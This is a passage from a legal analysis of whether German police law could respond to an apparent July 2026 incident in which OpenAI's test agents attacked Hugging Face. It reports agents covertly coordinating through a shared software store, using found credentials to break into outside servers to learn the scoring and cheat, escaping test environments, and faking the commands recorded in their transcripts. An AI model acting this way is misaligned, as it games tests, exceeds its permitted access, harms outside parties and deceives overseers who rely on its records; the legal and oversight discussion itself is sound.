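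It is also disputed whether these rules apply before there is a concrete danger. In its brief in the Karlsruhe proceedings, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2024) argued that Bavaria's rule on responsibility is tailored to concrete danger and that judges cannot simply read it into the lower threshold. The Bavarian Constitutional Court later applied the rules to Article 11a by analogy, but the Federal Constitutional Court may disagree.

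### The July 2026 break-in as a test

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software through a given weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents could not see each other's work, but they all installed software from the same store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

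The table also shows how German police law might have classified each stage if the servers had been in Munich and the police had known all the facts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Possible classification |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Agents use forbidden message boards during training, according to OpenAI | Suspected danger at most |
| 26 June | A model gains administrator access to the software store, according to OpenAI | Suspected danger; no outside target in view |
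| 8 July, evening | An agent starts the main message board | Suspected danger |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them | Concrete danger to Hugging Face's data |
| 11 July, early morning | An agent gets Hugging Face's server to disclose unrelated data | Present danger |
| 11 July, afternoon | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Harm under way |
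| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access | Danger to Hugging Face ends for now |
| After 13 July | Agents continue to compromise OpenAI's own systems, according to OpenAI | Danger continues at the operator |

From 10 July the police could have ordered the operator to stop the test. They could not have used Article 11a, because no person intended to harm Hugging Face, although the incident is widely called an attack.

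Suppose the police want to search the Munich operator's servers secretly in August. Their position is much stronger than in the expert survey example, because they can name the type of event (this operator's agents breaking into outside computers), the period (the next round of tests) and the team that runs the tests. If the event route covers accidents at all, these facts may be enough.

The search would probably still not be allowed. The agents threatened a company's data and servers, and a platform for sharing models is unlikely to be a weighty enough protected interest to justify deep covert surveillance. Agents that had worked their way into a hospital's network would be more likely to justify it.

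Open investigation also achieved a good deal. OpenAI let the three investigators work on its premises for six days and gave them more than 1,000 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters it had still not disclosed. The records were not entirely reliable either. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one, though only in small trials. This supports a legal right to inspect such records without the operator's permission, but it doesn't show that the police need spyware.

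The incident mostly gives the authorities grounds for open orders to the operator. The general clause protects property and the legal order, so they could require the operator to separate its agents properly, suspend similar tests until it had done so, and preserve the original logs.

The incident arose from particular models, a shared software store and faulty tasks. It does not make a data centre in Leipzig dangerous just because that centre uses the same chips to analyse X-rays. As with the general terrorist threat after 2001, proving that something can happen does not establish any fact about a particular place.

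Other AI laboratories are a harder case than the data centre in Leipzig. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. For a laboratory that tests strong agents, these incidents amount to considerably more than a general threat. But Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, and an industry-wide count is not enough to predict which laboratory's next test will go wrong.

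The count does support a finding of abstract danger, which is a basis for general rules. The state could require every laboratory to isolate its test agents and keep secure logs, and the police could act against a laboratory that ignored these rules before any agent escaped.

### Whether the thresholds come too late

Critics of the thresholds can point to the speed of the July incident. Little more than a day passed between the discovery of the credentials and agents running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The police would hardly have obtained a judge's order and installed spyware in that time. If the harm had been irreversible, they would have had the necessary facts only just before the disaster or just after it. The Court developed its case law in response to terrorism, which a society can survive and learn from. The Court accepts that absolute security is unattainable, which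 is reasonable for terrorism but less reassuring for a threat that society might not survive the first time.

Defenders can answer that earlier spyware would have achieved little. Officers would have had to read the records of tens of thousands of agents and notice within hours what the operator had not stopped. The later investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, and Wijk and colleagues still had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Proper isolation would have done more, and a regulator can demand it in advance without showing any danger. A power based on expert estimates would also have no natural end, because some expert will always give the next model a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The police could then watch every laboratory for as long as anyone builds models. Parliament can instead impose open duties on all developers, debate them in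 public and change them when they prove wrong.

For known laboratories, the defenders of the thresholds have the better argument. The thresholds restrict secret intrusion into people's lives but leave the state free to license, inspect and even forbid training runs, on far weaker grounds than the police would need for such intrusion. The critics' argument is strongest for unknown developers. Someone who rents chips under 40 false names will not report a training run, and no inspector will visit. The domestic intelligence services may not find that person either, because they do not deal with recklessness that has no political aim. Reporting duties and customer records would help, since a false name on a contract for 1,000 chips is a specific fact about a specific customer. That alone would justify questions and perhaps an open search with a judge's order, but not spyware.

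Parliament could also make developers produce the facts that the thresholds require. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 remains an opinion until somebody tests the model. If the law required tests for dangerous abilities at several points during training, a bad result could establish a concrete danger months before release, without lowering any threshold. This would work only if models could not cheat on the tests. In July, at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done.
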